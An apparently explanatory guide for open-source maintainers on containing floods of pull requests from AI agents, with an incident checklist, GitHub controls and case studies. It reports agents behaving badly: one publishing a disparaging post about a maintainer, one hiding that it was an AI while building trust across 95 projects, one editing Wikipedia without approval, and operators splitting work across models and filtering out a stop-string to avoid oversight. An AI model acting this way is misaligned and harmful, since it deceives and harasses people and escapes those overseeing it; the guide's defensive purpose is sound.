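> Our bug-finding agent opened ten pull requests here between 02:20 and 02:47 UTC because of a fault on our side. We turned it off at 02:48, and you don't need to review the pull requests now. We'll post a list by 10:00 and can close the duplicates if you agree. Please tell us if you've seen anything else from the agent.

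If Lee had ignored the alert and the timer had continued until 07:30, the project would have received 96 pull requests, which would take 24 hours to review at 15 minutes each. If the agent had paused automatically at its seventh submission, the project would have received six pull requests and Lee could have slept until morning.

### One-page checklist

Before an incident:

- [ ] Name the owner and a backup, and make sure both can stop the agent from a phone.
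- [ ] Let anyone on call stop the agent without permission.
- [ ] Keep the playbook somewhere that doesn't depend on the agent's systems.

In the first ten minutes:

- [ ] Compare the runs with the schedule, and open the two newest submissions.
- [ ] Stop the agent unless you can show that the alert is false.
- [ ] Check that no new pull requests, issues or comments are appearing.

In the first hour:

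- [ ] Save the records before deleting anything.
- [ ] List everything the agent created, from both the log and the platform.
- [ ] Look for other timers, keys, accounts, child agents and affected projects.
- [ ] Send each affected project one message from a person.

On the same day:

- [ ] Ask the maintainer how to clean up.
- [ ] Keep the most useful fix for each bug, and close the other copies with as few notifications as possible.
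- [ ] Record the closed copies as duplicates.

Before restarting:

- [ ] Recreate the fault and confirm that the fix prevents it.
- [ ] Remove leftover keys, accounts and timers.
- [ ] Do a trial run that writes nothing, then check the project.
- [ ] Set a cap of one, and name the person who will watch.
- [ ] Have a second person check this list.

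## What a project can do about an agent it does not run

A maintainer can't work through that checklist for a stranger's agent, because the kill switch is on someone else's machine and perhaps nobody knows whose. The maintainer can still limit what the project accepts, how much of it, and from whom, but most ways of tightening these limits also turn away some people who have done nothing wrong.

### Two agents that maintainers couldn't trace

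The agent that disparaged Scott Shambaugh began with an ordinary pull request. According to Willison (2026), its GitHub account, crabby-rathbun, proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib in response to an issue labeled "Good first issue". Matplotlib reserves some easy tasks for new programmers to learn on. Shambaugh closed the pull request, and the agent replied with a link to its blog post.

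Shambaugh then tried to find out who was running the agent. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he plotted the account's activity and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. It published the post eight hours in and kept going for about 51 more. Days later it was still submitting code to other projects, and nobody had claimed it.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer*. The agent had its own accounts and scheduled jobs, and the operator had switched between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything it did. Any one company that received a complaint would therefore have had only part of the record and could have stopped only part of the agent's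 work.

Another agent active that month was harder to notice because its code was good. An account named Kai Gritun appeared on 1 February and opened 103 pull requests across 95 repositories within two weeks, according to Apostol's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*. These resulted in 23 commits across 22 projects, according to a CSO Online article copied on longform.social. The account's profile didn't disclose that it belonged to an AI, which came out when the agent emailed Nolan Lawson, a maintainer who works for the security company Socket, to offer paid services.

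Most of the 95 projects saw a single pull request, so a maintainer looking at their own queue would not have noticed a flood. A limit of one pull request per account in every project would have blocked at most eight of the 103. Apostol compares the pattern to the way attackers build trust before slipping in malicious code, although the merged changes were correct fixes.

### Six responses, from mildest to most severe

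| Response | Whom it affects | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the operator to stop | The operator | Everything, until a person acts |
| Close and label | The sender of that pull request | The next pull request |
| Cap open pull requests | Anyone without write access who reaches the cap | A few from each account, plus drafts, issues and comments |
| Restrict to known contributors | Every newcomer | Agents that already have a merged change |
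| Block the account | One account | A second account |
| Turn pull requests off | Everyone, including the maintainers | Issues and comments |

If one account is sending a pull request every few minutes, the maintainer should go straight to blocking it and investigate afterwards. A block is harsh on that account, but it doesn't affect anyone else and is easy to lift.

#### Asking the operator

A comment on the pull request may reach only the agent. The Matplotlib agent answered for itself, and other maintainers describe getting what look like unedited AI replies within minutes. The message should therefore ask for something that requires a person, and give an address outside the project, because a blocked account can't reply there:

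> This account has opened nine pull requests here since Monday for the same three bugs, so we've blocked it for now. Please turn off whatever is opening them. Then email the address in our README yourself, not through the agent, and tell us what you changed, and we'll unblock you.

#### Closing, labelling and archiving

Closing a duplicate with a label such as "duplicate" takes seconds and lets a well-built agent know not to treat the fix as rejected. GitHub also lets administrators archive a pull request. According to the newsletter Main Branch, archiving closes and locks the pull request and hides it from everyone except administrators. Anyone else who follows the link gets a "not found" error.

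Archiving works well for spam and abuse because it keeps the evidence out of public view without destroying it. It works poorly for duplicates submitted in good faith, because an agent that checks the project for its earlier work would probably not find an archived pull request and might submit the fix again.

#### Restricting who can contribute

GitHub has two kinds of restriction. The temporary kind lasts from 24 hours to six months and covers comments and issues as well as pull requests. GitHub's *Limiting interactions in your repository* lists three levels:

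- The mildest stops accounts less than 24 hours old that have no earlier contributions.
- The middle level stops anyone who has never had a change accepted into the project's main branch.
- The strictest stops everyone without write access.

The mildest level would have stopped Kai Gritun's account only on its first day. The middle level would have kept out both February agents and every human newcomer at first, but it would not have stopped Kai Gritun from returning to any of the 22 projects that had already accepted its work.

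The permanent restriction, introduced in February 2026, lets only collaborators (people with write access) open pull requests. Everyone else can still read and comment on them. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub extends contribution controls from PRs to issues* (2026) reports that GitHub added a matching restriction for issues in June. If a project restricts only pull requests, the same agent may file issues instead.

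#### Turning pull requests off

The February update also lets a project disable pull requests completely. According to GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026), nobody can then open a new one or see the existing ones. This suits a read-only copy of a project whose real work happens elsewhere. During a flood, it also hides the pull requests that the maintainer and the operator need to sort through, so the maintainer should either save a list of them first or use the collaborators-only setting, which leaves them visible.

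### How GitHub's cap works

GitHub introduced its cap on open pull requests in June 2026. An administrator of a public repository can limit how many pull requests each user without write access has open there at once. GitHub says that a user who reaches the limit must close or merge one before opening another, but users without write access normally can't merge, so they have to close one or wait for a maintainer to close or merge one.

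Four details decide what the cap can do:

- Only open pull requests that aren't drafts count towards it.
- Pull requests that Copilot or another AI agent opens for a user count towards that user's cap.
- Administrators can put up to 100 trusted people on a bypass list, which exempts them from the cap without giving them write access.
- People with write access are exempt automatically.

The exemption for drafts is sensible for people, who often share unfinished work to get early advice, but it puts no limit on an agent that opens everything as a draft, as GitHub's own Agentic Workflows does by default. Drafts can still set off automated tests, even if reviewers filter them out of their queue.

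In August, GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* announced that an organisation can set the cap for all its repositories at once. This saves administrators from configuring each one, but it may not limit an account's total pull requests across them.

The cap limits how many pull requests are open at once, not how many an account sends in total. Suppose a stranger runs the nightly agent against a project with a cap of three, and it finds the same three bugs five nights in a row. If the maintainer leaves the first three pull requests open, the agent can't open any more. If the maintainer closes them each morning, the agent can open three more each night, for a total of 15, the same as with no cap. To stop the repeats, a maintainer can leave one copy of each fix open until the operator answers, or block the account.

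But if a faulty timer starts a burst of 12 runs within a few minutes, the cap lets through three pull requests instead of 36, regardless of what the maintainer does in the morning.

The cap also doesn't stop an agent that sends one pull request to each of many projects. GitHub acknowledges this and says it is exploring controls that work across repositories. It was also developing a similar cap for issues. Until GitHub can limit an account's total pull requests across projects, someone has to check an account's activity in other projects to catch another case like Kai Gritun.

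### DataFusion's attempt to keep up

Apache DataFusion, a database engine that other programs build on, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request there each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Reviewing those at 15 minutes each would take one person three hours, longer than the account took to open them.

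Andrew Lamb, a maintainer, describes the response in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (2026). Lamb had always tried to match a contributor's effort with an equally careful review. That stopped making sense once a short prompt could produce a large change. Some of the accounts involved had submitted more than 500 pull requests, far more than anyone was likely to have read closely. The project made four changes:

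1. It capped contributors without write access at three open pull requests, not counting drafts.
2. It added a rule asking agents to open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight, and began closing unsupervised ones sooner.
3. It used a script to label "Prolific Authors", who were probably putting little effort into each change. Maintainers then closed those authors' pull requests much more readily if questions went unanswered or the replies were plainly unedited AI output.
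4. It moved automated tests to contributors' own copies of the repository, where they use the contributor's computing allowance.

The fourth change had the clearest result. On some days in the autumn, tests had waited more than seven hours to start. After the change, the time to run them in the main repository fell to minutes. The change also moved the load to the people creating it. A stranger's faulty agent can still fill the review queue, but it can no longer delay other people's tests.

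The number of open pull requests was still climbing when Lamb wrote on 1 December. This doesn't show that the cap failed, since nobody knows how long the queue would have been without it. A per-account cap can stop any one account from dominating the queue, but the queue can still grow if the number of accounts is growing, as it was here. With a cap of three, 167 accounts can keep 501 pull requests open.

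Lamb also began sending more changes back, including some that other maintainers had approved, apparently because a coding agent had already done so. One pull request shrank from over 1,200 changed lines to 191 before it was merged. Separately, different authors kept sending patches for special cases in one part of the query planner, and each patch introduced new bugs that produced wrong answers. The maintainers stopped taking the patches and started on a general design. This may be the only lasting remedy for that sort of flood, because agents that look for individual failures will keep finding new ones until somebody fixes the cause.

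### Choosing a cap

After a surge of automated batches, SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, capped open pull requests at seven, a much looser limit than DataFusion's. Evgeni, the maintainer who announced the cap, later explained in *SciPy limit the number of open PRs* that the project chose that number because some regular contributors don't have write access and often have several pull requests open. SciPy also put several people on the bypass list, and Evgeni thought in hindsight that the list might have allowed a tighter cap.

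Evgeni knew of no harm and no significant benefit from SciPy's cap, and guessed that SciPy's problem had never been very acute. A cap of seven would have stopped five of the 12 pull requests that one account sent to DataFusion, and a cap of three would have stopped nine.

A cap of one, the tightest, has a drawback that the numbers don't measure. Evgeni saw one on another project and described it as an unpleasant signal to well-meaning occasional contributors that they aren't welcome. This is one person's reaction, but a project that depends on volunteers has reason to take it seriously.

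A project can choose its cap on open pull requests by checking the most that each contributor without write access had open at once in the past few months. If all but four people stayed at three or below, a cap of three with those four on the bypass list would hardly bother anyone. A project that has not been flooded and has little spare time could reasonably follow SciPy and set a loose cap in advance, since a loose cap does no harm and will still limit a scheduled agent that keeps opening pull requests.

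GitHub quotes more enthusiastic maintainers. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project that builds AI agents, said the cap had "helped us want to review pull requests again", because a pull request no longer seemed likely to be one of ten careless ones from the same person. GitHub chose the quotation to promote the feature, and Tindle gives no figures. But maintainers' willingness to review matters, and a count of open pull requests wouldn't measure it.

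### What happens to pull requests that maintainers flag

The best figures on closing and labelling come from a November 2026 study by Raskin and colleagues. They collected 1,786 "slop" pull requests by searching labels and titles for terms such as "slop" or "AI spam".

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Repositories with at least one flagged pull request | 76 of 10,000 |
| Closed without merging | 97.9% |
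| Merged | 0.6% |
| Median time until closed without merging | 0.27 days, or about six and a half hours |
| Disclosed AI use from the start | 13.9% |
| Disclosed it only after a maintainer asked | 1.6% |
| Sender protested | 4.1% |

The closure rate follows almost by definition, since maintainers seldom call something slop and then merge it. It doesn't measure how often maintainers reject AI work in general. The 76 repositories are a minimum, because many projects use other words. The search would not have matched a label like DataFusion's "Prolific Author".

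The quick closures help explain why a cap alone may limit an agent less than expected. If a project closes a sender's pull requests after six and a half hours each time, an agent capped at three open pull requests can still send about eleven a day.

Most of these senders didn't say they had used AI, which is a warning to any project that relies mainly on a rule requiring contributors to disclose it. The disclosure rate among all AI-assisted pull requests could be higher, because some of these senders may have been contributing to projects with no such rule, and maintainers may be quicker to flag a change when they suspect the sender is hiding something.

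Maintainers gave reasons of very different quality. In 42 cases the code didn't build, which anyone can check. In 117 the maintainer said only that the change looked AI-generated, and in 82 the maintainer cited the sender's profile. Few senders protested, which Raskin and colleagues take as partial reassurance that maintainers weren't mislabelling many people. But a newcomer who had written the code themselves might also leave without protesting.

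### Judging the sender or judging the work

In October, before describing DataFusion's new rules, Lamb explained in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026) which pull requests to review first. The plan gives priority to pull requests from people who use the software, from previous contributors, and from accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history, as well as to changes that other contributors have approved.

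The case for doing this is that attention given to strangers leaves less for other contributors. Lamb used to put new contributors first, as an investment in the community. By October, so many new pull requests were arriving that long-standing contributors often waited weeks for a reply, and larger projects stalled. Lamb also doubts that newcomers learn much when they pass review comments to an AI and paste back its answers.

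One objection to Lamb's tests is that everybody starts without a record. A student who opened an account last month and wants to fix a first bug fails three of the four, unless another contributor reviews the change first. Lamb concedes that this is a chicken-and-egg problem and trusts motivated people to find a way round it. Some will, but a project can't count the people who gave up, so it would have trouble noticing if Lamb were wrong.

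An agent can also build up a sender's record. Kai Gritun's account was two weeks old and would have failed a check on account age, but 22 projects would already have counted it as a previous contributor. If more projects trust senders based on their merged changes, operators will have more reason to collect them.

GitHub plans to let contributors exceed the cap automatically if they have a merged pull request, an older account or membership of the organisation. Newcomers can still open three pull requests, which is enough for a first contribution. If a project uses the same signals to decide who may submit at all, newcomers can't open any. So it seems better to start with a cap on every outsider, and to restrict submissions to known contributors only when the cap isn't enough, for a few days at a time.

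A project can also set requirements for the work itself, which a newcomer can meet on the first day. AutoGPT had around 150 open pull requests in May 2026, many of them from agents. According to GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, better documentation for contributors made no difference, because agents didn't go looking for it. AutoGPT then put short instruction files beside the code, where agents do read them, and added these requirements:

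- Agents must fill in the project's template, or the project will close the pull request.
- New server code needs tests that cover at least 80% of it, and GitHub won't allow a merge until the automated checks pass.
- The contributor must sign a legal agreement on a separate website, and the project closes the pull request if nobody has signed within a week.

Tindle says AutoGPT now almost never gets pull requests that don't work, but it does get working ones that don't fit its plans, and refusing those still takes a person's judgement. Signing the agreement requires logging in through a browser. Agents were bad at this in May, so the agreement acts as a check that a human is involved, though that may not last long.

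None of these requirements stops a duplicate, since the fifth copy of a good fix passes the same tests as the first. But a project can address the most common cause of duplicates by adding a line to its instruction files that tells agents to search open and closed pull requests for the same bug before starting. That line would reach any agent that reads the file, including one whose operator never thought to ask for a search.

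### Wikipedia's older rules for bots

Wikipedia has dealt with strangers' automated programs since 2002, and its volunteers worked out rules for them long before AI agents existed. The 2024 text of Wikipedia's bot policy puts most of the burden on the operator before the bot starts:

- The operator must get approval for each task from a group of experienced volunteers, usually after a short supervised trial.
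- The bot needs its own account, which must make clear that it is a bot and who runs it.
- It should work slowly enough for people to review its edits, and not exceed 20 edits a minute without explicit approval.
- The operator must repair any damage.
- Any administrator may block an unapproved bot without further discussion.

The policy also recommends, but does not require, a way for other people to switch the bot off. For example, a bot could check a particular page before it acts and stop if somebody has changed it.

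A software project could borrow most of this. Dana could ask the maintainers before pointing the nightly agent at their code, agree on a trial of ten pull requests, and have her submitter read a file in the project before every write. The maintainers could then stop the agent themselves by changing the file to "off". The rate of 20 a minute would be too high for pull requests. An editor can undo a bad edit with a click, but a pull request takes perhaps 15 minutes to review, so a maintainer with one hour a week can handle four in that time.

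Prior approval would also have made Kai Gritun's approach laborious, because its operator would have needed permission from 95 projects. But GitHub has no common approval process, so each project would have to run its own, and an operator who ignored the rule would face no consequences until somebody noticed.

Wikipedia ran into that problem in March 2026. An account called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles before volunteers recognised the style as AI-generated, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. When they asked, it said it was an agent built on Claude. An editor posted a string of characters that makes Claude models refuse to continue, and the agent went quiet. The string had no effect when somebody tried it again days later. An editor searched the agent's public code and found that the operator had changed it in between. Posting text to stop an agent works only until the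 operator filters that text out.

Editors disagreed about whether their rules covered such agents. Some thought the existing rule on bot-like editing was enough. Others objected that this agent had edited at a human pace, so measures designed to catch fast bots would have missed it. Both can be right. The approval rule applies to automated editing at any speed, and the agent accepted this in a blog post quoted in Gizmodo's *AI agent runs the 'I'm being censored' playbook*: "I hadn't filed for approval, I was editing at scale, I got blocked. Fair". But the editors had no dependable way to detect the agent.

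Later that month, English Wikipedia's editors banned the use of AI to write or rewrite articles, with exceptions for polishing one's own text and for translation. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* explains that the earlier guideline had covered only new articles. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the change, had agents in mind as well as people, and said that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". The new guideline is about text, so it would not cover an agent that only sorted pages into categories, but the bot policy still would.

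### Projects that triage with their own agents

*PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes several projects that have stopped trying to review strangers' code and use their own agents instead. Flue, a framework for building agents, automatically closes every outside pull request and turns it into an issue or a discussion. The drawing tool tldraw also refuses outside pull requests. Vercel, a web hosting company, still accepts them for its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI software, but has its own agents reproduce each reported bug, write a fix and review it before a person merges anything.

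Vercel's reason is that it can learn how far to trust an agent whose instructions it wrote and whose record it has seen, which it can't do with a stranger's agent. The project had over 1,000 open issues and nearly 800 pull requests in late June. Four weeks after the agents started, Vercel said they were writing 25–35% of the pull requests it merged and closing 70–80% of issues. Those are the company's own figures, and some of the closed issues may not have been solved.

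This approach suits duplicates well, because two bug reports are easier to combine than two patches. Newcomers can still take part by reporting bugs and confirming fixes, as users of the web framework Astro now do, but they don't write the fixes. The approach also costs money. AutoGPT's test system starts eight agents for each pull request it examines, so 36 duplicate pull requests would start 288 agents. AutoGPT now runs the system only on very small and very large pull requests.

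A triage agent needs limits of its own, because strangers decide how much work it gets. The best-documented triage agent is OpenClaw's bot, ClawSweeper. A June 2026 copy of its *Automation Limits* allows 128 AI workers in total. It keeps 32 free for urgent requests and another 32 for jobs still starting up, so routine scheduled review gets at most 64. When urgent work increases, routine review shrinks, if necessary to a single worker. A flood of new pull requests can therefore slow routine review, but it can't take the workers a maintainer needs for urgent work.

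ClawSweeper also avoids duplicate reviews. If somebody edits a pull request a dozen times in an hour, its queue combines the notifications and the bot reviews the latest version. Leases keep two workers from reviewing the same item. When the bot turns issues into fixes, it starts at most five per sweep by default.

A loop between a review agent and a bug-fixing agent is harder to limit when a stranger runs the bug-fixing agent. Each operator sees only half of the loop in their own records, and both may think their agent is being responsive. The project can end the loop by allowing its review agent two comments on a pull request and then requiring a person to restart the review.
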